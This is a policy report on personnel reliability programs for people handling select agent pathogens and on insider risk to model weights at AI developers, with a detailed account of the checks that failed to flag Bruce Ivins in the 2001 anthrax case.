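# Personnel reliability programs in select agent laboratories and insider risk at AI developers

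## What is a personnel reliability program, and whom is it meant to stop?

A personnel reliability program is an ongoing system for certifying, monitoring and, where necessary, removing people in sensitive positions. It is meant to stop insiders who misuse their authorized access by choice, under pressure or for pay. Locks and passwords do little to stop these people because they already have access. The US armed forces run such a program for people who work with nuclear weapons, and some American laboratories run one for scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. The government tightened its checks on those scientists after the FBI concluded that an Army researcher had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Companies that build advanced AI now have a related problem, because some of their employees have access to files that could do great damage if stolen.

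Personnel reliability programs come from the nuclear weapons program. The Department of Defense's rules date back to at least April 1981, the date of the version that its directive *Nuclear Weapon Personnel-Reliability Program* replaced. Under an Air Force instruction, certifying officials screen, select and monitor the people who work with the weapons, and order the removal of anyone whose reliability is in doubt. In 2006 Dale Klein, then a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to keep "only the most reliable people" in nuclear duties, a remark quoted in Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Personnel Reliability Program back to basics review*. The program still runs, and the Energy Department has a similar one, the Human Reliability Program, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025).

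### What an insider could take

Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates because they could severely harm health or agriculture. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has some sixty entries, including Ebola virus, the poison ricin, several livestock pathogens and a bacterium that attacks rice.

Tier 1 agents are the select agents that officials judge most dangerous if misused, and the people who work with them face extra checks. The tier dates to a 2010 presidential order. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on shortening the list, quotes the order's test: "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse", combined with the potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Tier 1 now has fifteen entries, including the agents of anthrax, plague and smallpox. It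 also includes foot-and-mouth disease virus, which rarely infects people, but an outbreak could ruin a country's livestock trade, and the test counts economic harm.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers learned in training that make it work, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now well behind the frontier. A thief avoids those costs and, by RAND's account, needs only two other things to use stolen weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, which is small enough for an engineer to remember and which a thief might also work out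 from the weights.

Someone who steals a culture has to keep it alive, grow it, and prepare it in a form that will spread or poison, while trying not to infect himself. This takes skill and a place to work, but he does not need to steal much. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, a guidance page from the preparedness office of the US health department, notes that a laboratory can grow large quantities of bacteria or viruses from a minimal sample, and that some of the agents occur in nature anyway. It cites an expert report that concluded from this that the traditional programs for nuclear and chemical weapons do not suit pathogens. An officer can count warheads, but the loss of a few drops from a flask may go unnoticed.

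Model weights pose the same problem to a greater degree. A stolen copy is exact and works as soon as the thief loads it on suitable hardware. The original stays in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing, and the owner cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

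AI developers do have two advantages over select agent laboratories. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorized copy is easier to detect on a network if someone is monitoring it. And most work with a model doesn't require reading the full weights, because employees can use the model through software that doesn't give them the file, whereas a microbiologist has to handle the organism.

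### Four kinds of insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines "insider" more broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, which takes in contractors, repair staff and people who left years ago. A program has to watch all of these people, but it hopes to stop only a small number of them, whose motives vary.

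A volunteer acts on a grievance or for a cause without anyone approaching him. CISA describes employees who leak information or sabotage equipment to "get even" for being fired or for missing a promotion or bonus. Others act to promote a political or social objective. Nearly all of CISA's examples of grievances arise after hiring, so a check on the day of hiring would not have found them.

A recruited insider works for a state, a rival company or a criminal group, usually for money. CISA calls this a collusive threat and lists fraud, intellectual property theft and espionage as its usual aims. RAND lists bribery among the ways to steal weights and treats "candidate placement", in which the outsider gets its own person hired, as a separate method. The difference matters when designing checks, because a planted candidate has something to hide when he applies, while an employee who takes a bribe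 may have had a spotless record for five years. It can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, but the conviction does not by itself establish who approached whom.

A coerced insider may have no grievance and want no money, but act because someone is threatening him or his family, or threatening to expose a secret. CISA has no separate category for this person, since its intentional insiders act for personal benefit or out of grievance. RAND lists extortion separately from bribery, and the distinction is useful because a person under threat may want help. He has a reason to keep quiet and comply if every admission ends in dismissal. If he can report the threat without losing his career, the employer learns of the attempt before any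 theft takes place.

Careless insiders fall outside the strict definition because they mean no harm, but outsiders can exploit their mistakes. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, such as by holding a secure door open for a stranger, from accidents, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong address. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's online collection, recommends better training and procedures for honest mistakes and better engagement of workers for negligence. Certifying people as reliable does not eliminate careless mistakes. In 2007 an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, which Malmstrom Air Force Base discussed in its review of the nuclear program.

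RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a serious effort. Their agreement was based on judgment rather than a count of cases, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. Still, it influenced the five security levels that RAND proposed for AI developers. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most capable states. Defenses against insiders first appear at the third level, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only the second.

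The mix of insiders probably differs between the two fields. A pathogen is most useful to someone who knows how to work with it, as a scientist with access does, so a lone volunteer can carry out an attack himself. Model weights are as useful to a buyer as to the company that trained them, so an AI employee is a more attractive target for bribery or threats and need not have any plan of his own for the model.

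### Four tools

Screening means checking a person's past before granting access. It can be as limited as a criminal record search, but ASPR describes more extensive programs with interviews of character references, psychological testing, credit checks, drug tests, polygraph examinations and a review of complete medical records. Screening works best against planted candidates and applicants whose history shows a problem, such as a past theft or debts that would make a bribe tempting. It works poorly against volunteers whose grievances form later, and it does little to predict who will be careless.

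Continued monitoring follows screening. Colleagues and supervisors report worrying changes, employees report their own troubles, and the program repeats its medical and psychological examinations at intervals. Monitoring also covers computer systems. To protect model weights, RAND recommends logging every sensitive interaction and having both software and staff look for anomalies. Monitoring is the main tool against volunteers and against employees whom an outsider recruits after they are hired, because in both cases something changes while the person is on the job. Self-reporting is also the best chance of reaching a coerced employee in time.

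Limiting who has access requires no judgment of character. A person who cannot reach the material cannot steal or lose it, whatever his motives, so this tool works against all four kinds of insider. RAND calls cutting the number of people with access to the weights a critical component of defense against insiders. As an invented example, suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one turns is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. With 50 people it is about 0.5%. A long access list is riskier than this calculation implies, because a recruiter could look over all 1,000 people and approach the one in the deepest trouble.

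The two-person rule requires that two authorized people be present for, or approve, a sensitive act. In a laboratory, a second scientist might have to be in the room when someone opens the freezer, and at an AI company, a second engineer might have to approve any command that copies weights. RAND calls the second arrangement multiparty authorization. The rule most hinders an insider who acts alone and on his own initiative. It also forces a recruiter to persuade two people, either of whom may report him, and lets a coerced employee truthfully tell a blackmailer that he is unable to do what is demanded. The second person also catches some careless mistakes, though far fewer if he approves requests without checking them.

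These tools overlap on purpose because each misses people whom another may catch. Even so, ASPR says personnel reliability measures "can help reduce but cannot eliminate" the risk.

### What the law requires

Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must first pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks the person against a legal list of disqualifying facts. For Tier 1 agents, the employer must also assess whether it can trust the person, both before and during access, and meet further monitoring and reporting requirements. According to ASPR, certain facilities, many of them federal, have gone further and set up full reliability programs modeled on nuclear ones, including polygraphs. For pathogens not on the select agent list, the standard biosafety manual recommends vetting and peer reporting but does not require them.

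AI developers have no comparable duty. In October 2026, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported that there was "no single, comprehensive federal law" on the development of AI. The White House accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed that September is voluntary. It is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and asks the companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the approach as "self-policing".

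Several states have gone further, but on other matters. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) summarizes their laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Tam does not list staff vetting among the duties. A company's published framework may well describe how it guards its weights, but the company largely decides whom to screen and how deeply. The main exception is work on classified government contracts, which requires security clearances. An engineer who has full access to the weights but does no classified work may never go through that screening.

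Federal advice on insider threats is available in a CISA guide that any organization may use, revised on September 9, 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA updates insider threat guide*). A Senate bill would go a little beyond advice. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on September 29, 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as combining reporting requirements with voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. According to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the bill would cover companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. Those companies would have to report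 their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats and the theft of model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

A company could meet that requirement by truthfully reporting that it vets hardly anyone, because the bill sets no minimum standard for vetting. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

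## How does the United States decide who may handle select agents?

Congress set a minimum screening requirement for access to pathogens. Everyone who wants access to a select agent must pass the FBI check, and Tier 1 staff must also pass an assessment by their employer. Military laboratories add a reliability program stricter than either.

### The security risk assessment

The FBI check dates from the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which Congress passed the year after the anthrax letters. The Act made the Attorney General responsible for assessing everyone who needs access to select agents. In 2004, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told laboratories that the Justice Department had given this work to the FBI. The CDC and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the Federal Select Agent Program, which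 registers laboratories and makes the final decision on each person's access.

The requirement does not apply only to laboratory scientists. Under the federal regulation *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* (eCFR), access means possessing an agent or having "the ability to gain possession" of one. A laboratory that only stores agents must therefore get approval for anyone who can open the freezer, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *Security Risk Assessment FAQ's* (2013). The responsible official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance, also needs approval, as do the official's deputies and certain owners and directors who manage the select agent work. A plumber does not need approval if an approved person escorts him and he cannot reach the agents.

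The laboratory's responsible official first adds the new person to its registration. The Federal Select Agent Program then issues a unique number for that person. The applicant completes FBI form FD-961, including the number, and gives fingerprints on two cards. Under the current procedure, described in the program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the responsible official reviews and signs the form, and the laboratory sends everything directly to the FBI rather than to the program.

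The package goes to the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, an FBI unit in Clarksburg, West Virginia. A lead analyst assigns each case to an analyst, who researches the applicant's record, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The 2002 Act (text on FindLaw) directs the use of criminal, immigration, national security and other electronic databases. The FBI reports its findings to the Federal Select Agent Program, which decides whether to grant access. The applicant has no access until then, according to the program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*.

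The analyst looks for a "restricted person", a legal category that comes from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists nine kinds. The program has no discretion here, and must refuse or withdraw access if the person:

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction, from any court, for such a crime;
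- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses a controlled drug unlawfully;
- is in the United States illegally;
- has a formal ruling against him as "a mental defective", the statute's phrase, or a past commitment to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that the State Department has found to support terrorism repeatedly, unless he is a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government;
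- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts on its behalf.

Other grounds are discretionary. The program may refuse, limit or revoke access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of a crime on a statutory list of terrorism offenses, of knowing involvement with a group that engages in terrorism or intentional violence, or of being an agent of a foreign power. No criminal charge is required. The program may also take these steps when it finds them necessary to protect public health and safety. The suspicion grounds are the part of the check most likely to stop a recruited insider with a clean record, but they work only if an agency already suspects the person.

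Approval lasts at most three years, whereas in 2004 it lasted five. It does not transfer when a researcher changes jobs. Under the 2013 procedure, someone who moved to another registered laboratory needed a full new assessment, although a visitor's approval status could be shared with the host for a fixed period. If a laboratory ends someone's access, the responsible official must tell the government immediately and give the reasons.

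The eCFR's *Administrative review* gives a person who receives a denial 180 calendar days to appeal in writing to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The appeal must state its factual basis, and the Secretary's decision is final within the department.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals that year, counting renewals and people who work at more than one site, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons. Those 18 refusals amount to about 4 for every 1,000 decisions, and the yearly total from 2015 to 2023 ranged from 10 to 30. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally according to the check, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one was restricted under the mental health category. Nobody was restricted under the terrorism categories. The four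 people who appealed all lost.

The immigration figure may include scientists who applied too early. According to a copy of the form FD-961 instructions on omb.report, if a foreign national files before entering the country, the immigration check will return no record of legal entry and the FBI will classify him as a restricted person. The annual report gives a single number for the whole category, so it is unclear how many such cases it includes.

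### What the check does not examine

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the assessment as an electronic records check, so an analyst can find only what some authority has already put on record. The FBI does not interview applicants, call their former employers, test them for drugs, look at their finances or arrange psychological examinations. Minor offenses do not disqualify an applicant, since the statutory bar applies only to crimes that carry more than a year in prison.

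A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined these gaps in *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a 2009 book on select agent research. The committee noted that nobody verifies applicants' answers to the form's question about current drug use. Depression and bipolar disorder do not count against an applicant, and neither does voluntary treatment, even in a hospital. The committee stated this explicitly because public consultations had shown that many scientists feared the opposite. It judged the databases adequate and possibly more numerous than those used for an ordinary security clearance.

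The check is also inflexible. An official deciding on a security clearance can consider how long ago an offense took place and what the person has done since, but the program cannot do this for a restricted person. A scientist with one felony conviction from the age of nineteen cannot be approved. The check will still pass a scientist who has frightened coworkers for the past six months if nobody has reported the behavior to the police.

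By the time of the committee's work, the program had turned down 192 of 31,349 applications. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. The committee thought the low refusal rate could mean either that the check was too lenient or that employers were weeding out ineligible people before they applied. The figures could not show which, because nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied. The success of more than a third of the appeals is a good argument for having a right of appeal.

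### The employer's judgment of Tier 1 staff

Section 11(f) of the select agent regulations (eCFR, *Security*) applies to every organization that holds a Tier 1 agent. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations held one. Tier 1 holders must describe in their security plans how they assess a person's suitability before granting access and how they continue to assess it afterwards. Only people who have passed the FBI check and their employer's assessment, and who remain under continuing assessment, may have access to the agent. Access outside normal working hours needs separate permission from the responsible official or that official's delegate.

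The regulation does not list what an employer must find out, but the Federal Select Agent Program's guidance offers suggestions and recommends a "whole person" assessment that weighs good and bad information together. An employer might verify degrees and licenses, look at where the applicant has lived, and ask references about the applicant's honesty, judgment, emotional stability, conflicting allegiances, and anything that could leave the applicant open to coercion. The FBI check covers none of these questions, which bear directly on the risk of recruited and coerced insiders.

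The employer can also consider offenses too minor for the FBI list and arrests that never led to a conviction. The program advises employers to count it in an applicant's favor if he volunteers an old arrest and against him if he tries to hide it. For supervisors, it suggests looking at complaints, exit interviews with former staff and how long their subordinates tend to stay. Drug tests and credit checks are optional, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on personnel suitability.

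Once a person has access, the employer must have procedures for self-reporting and peer reporting, in which employees report events or conditions in their own or each other's lives that could affect whether they can work safely or protect the agents. The employer must train employees in these procedures and continually monitor their suitability by methods it chooses. The program suggests annual performance and health evaluations, periodic checks of criminal records and visa status, and regular reviews of whether each person still needs access. If any of the nine statutory bars turns out to apply to a person, the responsible official must remove that person's access at once and notify the program.

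A separate provision requires Tier 1 organizations to hold annual insider threat briefings on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, all approved people on the organization's registration must attend, not only those who work with the Tier 1 agent.

Whether people make such reports depends on what they expect to happen afterward. The Federal Select Agent Program advises leaders to protect people from retribution for reporting, plan for false reports, set up appeals, and let people opt out of Tier 1 work. Opting out lets someone under strain or threat give up access without accusing themselves of anything. But these are recommendations, and an employer that ignores them may still meet the wording of section 11(f).

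The program's guidance also describes two officials who assist the responsible official. A certifying official confirms that each person meets the employer's standards. This official is ideally someone outside that person's chain of command, such as a human resources specialist, an occupational health physician or a scientist from another project. A reviewer oversees the assessment program and gives a second opinion on access decisions. If money is short, the responsible official may serve as his own reviewer, which removes much of the benefit of a second opinion.

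Federal inspectors review the plan and records, and they interview staff. At a minimum, they look for a written description of the program and evidence that the employer has enrolled and trained everyone involved. An employer could meet this minimum with a well-documented program that has never turned anyone away.

### From job offer to unescorted access

Suppose a university offers a postdoctoral job to Elena, a microbiologist who will work with the plague bacterium, a Tier 1 agent. The job advertisement mentioned a suitability assessment, as federal guidance suggests. Elena is an American citizen, but a colleague arriving from abroad would do well to wait until he had entered the country before filing his FBI form.

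The responsible official adds Elena to the university's registration and gives her the number the program issues for her. She completes form FD-961 and provides a photograph and two fingerprint cards. The responsible official signs the form, and the university mails the package to Clarksburg. In the meantime, Elena can start her job, but only on work that doesn't involve the agent. If she has to enter the plague laboratory for something unrelated to the agent, she must be trained first, and an approved colleague must stay with her the whole time.

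While the FBI searches its databases, the university does its own assessment. It confirms her doctorate and calls three references. One, her former supervisor, describes her as careful but says she left after an argument about authorship. County court records show an arrest for disorderly conduct at a student party eight years ago, with no conviction.

The certifying official, who works in human resources, asks Elena about the arrest and the authorship dispute in the interview. She had already mentioned the arrest on the university's own questionnaire, which counts in her favor. She says that the dispute went to a mediator and that she still writes papers with the supervisor, and he confirms this. The certifying official recommends her, and the reviewer, a university lawyer, agrees. Another university might have also asked for a drug test or a credit report, or skipped the interview, and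 still complied with the regulation.

The FBI finds nothing that bars Elena from access, and the program notifies the responsible official that she is approved for up to three years. She completes her safety and security training, enrolls in the occupational health program, attends the insider threat briefing and learns what she must report about herself and others. The responsible official then activates her card. She may enter the laboratory and handle the plague bacterium without an escort during working hours, but she needs his specific permission to come in at night.

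Two years later Elena's marriage ends and she begins to sleep badly. Under the university's procedures, she should report this if it could affect her work, and so should a colleague who notices. The likely result is a conversation and perhaps a few weeks away from the laboratory. If she were indicted for a serious crime, the responsible official would have to cut off her access that day.

### The Army's stricter program

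An Army scientist in Elena's position would face much more. The Army set up its Biological Personnel Reliability Program after its inspector general reviewed its biological laboratories in 2001, and based it on its existing program for chemical weapons. By April 2009 the program had over 600 members, according to the U.S. Army briefing *The Army Biological Personnel Reliability Program (BPRP)* (2009). Members included people who never touched a pathogen, such as guards who controlled access, staff who issued keys and cards, and drivers who moved agents without an escort.

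The commander or director of each laboratory appoints certifying officials, who admit people to the program and disqualify them. The commander acts as reviewing official and examines every disqualification. The certifying official first interviews the candidate about the program's obligations and any disqualifying facts, then reviews the candidate's personnel and security files. The candidate must have a current, favorable security investigation, and a military medical authority evaluates the candidate's health. The program also included a drug test, but as of April 2009 the Army had suspended it for federal civilians, including its own scientists, until it obtained approval for a list of positions to test.

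Automatic grounds for disqualification include a current diagnosis of drug or alcohol dependence, drug abuse within five years of the first interview, drug trafficking within fifteen years, any drug abuse while in the program, and inability to meet the job's safety requirements. The certifying official uses judgment in cases of alcohol-related incidents, older drug abuse, suicide attempts or threats, medical conditions that affect judgment or concentration, and "inappropriate attitude, conduct, or behavior". Hiding a potentially disqualifying fact also counts as misconduct. Candidates must also have a positive attitude toward the program and show qualities such as sound judgment in an emergency.

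After certification, members report on themselves, and their colleagues and supervisors observe them. The medical authority reviews their health every year, and investigators repeat the security check periodically.

The Army can take someone off duty without accusing him of anything. A medical restriction covers a temporary condition, such as an illness that impairs his work, and an administrative restriction covers a long absence. The Army suspends him when his reliability is in doubt or a medical condition persists. Suspension gives the certifying official time to investigate and must end in reinstatement or disqualification. Before disqualifying someone, the Army notifies him and lets him respond in writing, and the reviewing official has to approve the decision. He may later ask to requalify. A university can adopt this procedure, but section 11(f) contains nothing so detailed.

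The Department of Defense instruction *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016) applied a reliability program to Tier 1 agents across all the department's laboratories. The program covers anyone whose duties allow entry to rooms that contain Tier 1 agents, and people must pass the FBI check before they go through it. Officials must keep the number of people with access to a minimum. The instruction also provides for sharing the names of people who fail or leave the program with the department's other reliability programs. In civilian laboratories, by contrast, a new employer learns about an applicant's past suitability problems mainly by asking.

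### The argument of 2008 to 2012

In July 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime Army researcher, was responsible for the anthrax letters. A presidential working group, the federal government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and the National Academies committee then considered whether civilian laboratories should adopt a program like the military's.

Both panels advised against the most ambitious option, which was to extend the nuclear model to biology in general. Scientists would have faced random drug and alcohol tests, annual psychological assessments, video monitoring in the laboratory and observation of their behavior off duty. They would also have had to waive the privacy of their mental health records.

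One of the committee's reasons was that dangerous insiders are so rare that even a good test would flag mostly harmless people. It considered this a basic limit on any screening. False positives are also harmful in pathogen research because few people have the training, and a laboratory may be unable to replace a senior scientist. The rejected scientist remains in a small professional community, possibly with a new grudge. The committee acknowledged that it had no clear evidence that screening changes how people behave later, so this last worry was conjecture.

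The committee also warned of complacency. It cited a society of industrial psychologists that had cautioned about an employer that introduces an honesty test for applicants, stops using its cameras because it thinks the problem is solved, and ends up with more theft.

The committee was similarly cautious about particular checks. It found too little evidence that drug testing would significantly reduce insider risk, but thought the government could consider a mandatory test for the most dangerous agents if it ever divided the list into tiers. On credit checks, it could find no level of debt at which a person becomes a risk, and pointed out that many trainees have large student loans and that scientists from abroad may have no American credit history. Money had also become less useful as a warning sign. One analysis of Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007 found that money was the sole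 motive for 74 percent of one earlier group, but for only 7 percent, or one person, after 1990. The committee did think that sudden unexplained wealth deserved attention once someone was on the job. The main change it asked for was a broader appeal process, closer to the one for security clearances.

Both panels also feared that intrusive rules would drive good scientists out of the field or the country. They instead recommended a "culture of responsibility" in which laboratories discuss security openly, people report problems in themselves and others, and a troubled researcher can give up access temporarily without punishment or stigma.

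Derrin Culp argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2013) that biologists and their regulators had played down the insider problem. His best point is that the panels rejected most intrusive measures because the evidence for them was thin, but offered little evidence that a culture of responsibility works either. They also did not discuss how many people an insider might kill. If the worst case is an engineered virus that spreads through an airport, it could be worth flagging some innocent scientists to stop one guilty one, but the panels never weighed that tradeoff.

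Culp also asked why university scientists should be exempt from measures that others already accepted. By then the Army was randomly testing its microbiologists for drugs, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was giving its own annual psychological assessments. He argued that privacy laws should not rule out such measures because Congress could change them. In response to fears that the measures would drive away talent, he cited a 2009 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that people in nuclear weapons and electronic intelligence work widely accepted "extremely intrusive monitoring". That evidence is limited because anyone who found the monitoring unacceptable had probably left or never applied. Culp, like the panels, had no data showing that his preferred measures catch insiders.

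In October 2012, the government issued a rule that carried out the 2010 presidential order on tiers. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) announced the Tier 1 list and the new duties of pre-access assessment and ongoing monitoring. The National Academies committee had made tiers a condition for drug testing, but the agencies left the tests optional.

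Section 11(f) requires screening and monitoring, so Culp overstated his case when he complained that the rule did not mandate "any additional screening or monitoring". But he was right that it leaves the substance to each employer. The draft rule would have required the responsible official to have appropriate training and expertise, but the agencies dropped this requirement after public comment. Culp also objected that the accompanying guidance gave no role to medical or mental health professionals. The program's current FAQ lists occupational health physicians and employee counselors as possible certifying officials, though no laboratory has to use one.

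Culp also noted that the guidance gave three examples of an insider threat: an impostor who joins a laboratory to steal, an employee who acts under coercion or manipulation, and one who becomes a threat after a major life event. None of them fits a scientist with a long-standing grievance or mental illness, which is how he read the Ivins case. The objection still applies because the same examples remain in the program's guidance.

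The rules have changed little since. As of August 2026, the regulation on the FBI check was last amended in January 2017, and the Agriculture Department's version of the security rules, which includes section 11(f), was last amended in September 2018. The latest entry in the revision history of the Federal Select Agent Program's suitability guidance is from June 2022, when the program clarified the requirements for the annual briefings.

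## Why did the checks not flag the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters?

Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a psychiatric history that began before the Army hired him in 1980. He had signed a form that let the government read his medical records, but nobody read them. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and doubts about his guilt persist. Whether or not he mailed the letters, the people responsible for checking him missed much that they could have found.

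### The letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of powdered anthrax spores from a street mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. Two, postmarked September 18, went to the news anchor Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators believe another reached a publishing company in Boca Raton, Florida, but never found it. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The Postal Service closed its Brentwood mail center in Washington, where two of the dead had worked, for more than two years.

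The spores suggested a laboratory source, although the notes in the envelopes read like the work of Islamist terrorists. The spores were of the Ames strain, which came from a Texas cow in 1981 and went to the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The institute had since shared the strain, and investigators found it at 15 American and three foreign laboratories. They collected 1,070 samples and tested them for four mutations found in the mailed spores. Only eight had all four, and investigators used records to trace all eight to RMR-1029, a batch Ivins had prepared in 1997 and kept in his laboratory's cold room.

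For years before that result came in 2007, the best-known suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute from 1997 to 1999. Many people had named him to the FBI, and he seemed to know how one might spread anthrax by mail. In 2001 he had also filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats the disease, though he had a persistent infection that would explain them. The genetic work cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. The government paid him almost $6 million, according to *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023), a lecture by the forensic psychiatrist who led the later review of Ivins's records.

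### What people knew about Ivins

Ivins joined the institute after a doctorate at the University of Cincinnati and two years of research at the University of North Carolina. Over 27 years he became one of the country's leading experts on growing and purifying anthrax spores, mostly for vaccine tests. Colleagues thought he was eccentric and harmless. He juggled at children's parties and wrote clever poems for departing coworkers, according to CBS News' *Panel*. In 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilians.

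Other people had seen something different, though each saw only part of it:

- 1977 or 1978: In North Carolina, Ivins stole a fellow researcher's laboratory notebooks. She belonged to Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority he had fixated on since a member refused to go out with him in college. He also broke into the sorority's house there and later into another in West Virginia. He described the burglaries to prosecutors in 2008.
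- About 1979: He saw a psychiatrist, to whom he revealed what the reviewers of his records later considered a dangerous side. He gave her name on his disclosure forms when the Army hired him.
- Early 1980s: He spray-painted the sorority's initials outside his former colleague's new home in Maryland and rented a post office box in the name of the man she lived with. She came to suspect him of vandalizing her property.
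- 1999 and 2000: He wrote to two women from work about paranoid and delusional thoughts that he could not control. He had also stolen one woman's e-mail password and was reading her messages.
- 2000: He began taking antidepressant and antipsychotic drugs. A therapist quit because she feared he might kill someone, Saathoff says. Ivins wrote to a friend in March 2001 that a therapist had "wanted to get me put in jail".
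- Summer 2001: Managers considered moving him from anthrax to another disease, and one recalled that he became upset.
- August to October 2001: The institute's door records captured long hours that he spent alone in the containment laboratory at night.
- December 2001 to early 2002: The American Society for Microbiology asked its members for tips on the FBI's behalf. The woman whose notebooks he had stolen replied, and she told investigators that he was obsessive and unstable.
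- December 2001 and April 2002: Ivins swabbed parts of his building for stray anthrax without permission. The first time, he found some, cleaned it up and did not tell the technician whose desk it was on. The second time, he ignored a supervisor's order to get approval first. The Army opened a formal inquiry.
- September 2004: The Army granted him a security clearance.
- November 2007: The FBI searched his home, and the Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain.
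- March 2008: He failed to report a laboratory accident immediately, and the Army suspended his access to all laboratories. Days later his wife found him unconscious after an apparent overdose.
- July 2008: He told a therapy group that he planned to kill coworkers. Police took him to a hospital, and he was free again two weeks later, over a counselor's objections. He died on July 29 after another overdose.

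The door records are the most precise of these signs. From January to July 2001, Ivins averaged about an hour and a quarter a month in the containment suite outside working hours, for a total of 8 hours and 48 minutes. In September he spent 31 hours and 28 minutes there, about 25 times that average, and in December about three hours. Casual visits are unlikely because people must change clothes to enter and shower to leave. The Department of Justice found no experiment that needed so much time, although checking a colleague's mice gave him a reason for short visits on five nights around the end of September. Ivins told investigators that he went there to escape a difficult home life. The institute had kept electronic records of entries since August 1998, but such records can help stop an insider only if someone reads them while he still has access.

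### The checks that existed, and those that did not

The FBI's select agent check did not exist when the anthrax letters were mailed. It began after the 2002 Act, and its list of disqualifying facts became law only on October 26, 2001, more than two weeks after the second batch of letters. The Army's reliability program for its biological laboratories also came later. In September 2001, only the Army's ordinary hiring, clearance and medical checks could have kept Ivins from the flask.

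In 1980, the federal Office of Personnel Management did the background checks on new laboratory employees, a spokeswoman for the institute told CBS News. After that, the institute relied heavily on employees to disclose their own medical problems on an annual form. Ivins left his psychiatric history off it. The institute did not routinely test its civilian scientists for drugs or alcohol.

Ivins must have passed the FBI check once it existed, because he kept his access to anthrax until November 2007. None of the nine legal bars seems to have applied to him. Apparently nobody had caught him committing the burglaries, he got his drugs on prescription, and he had gone to psychiatrists voluntarily.

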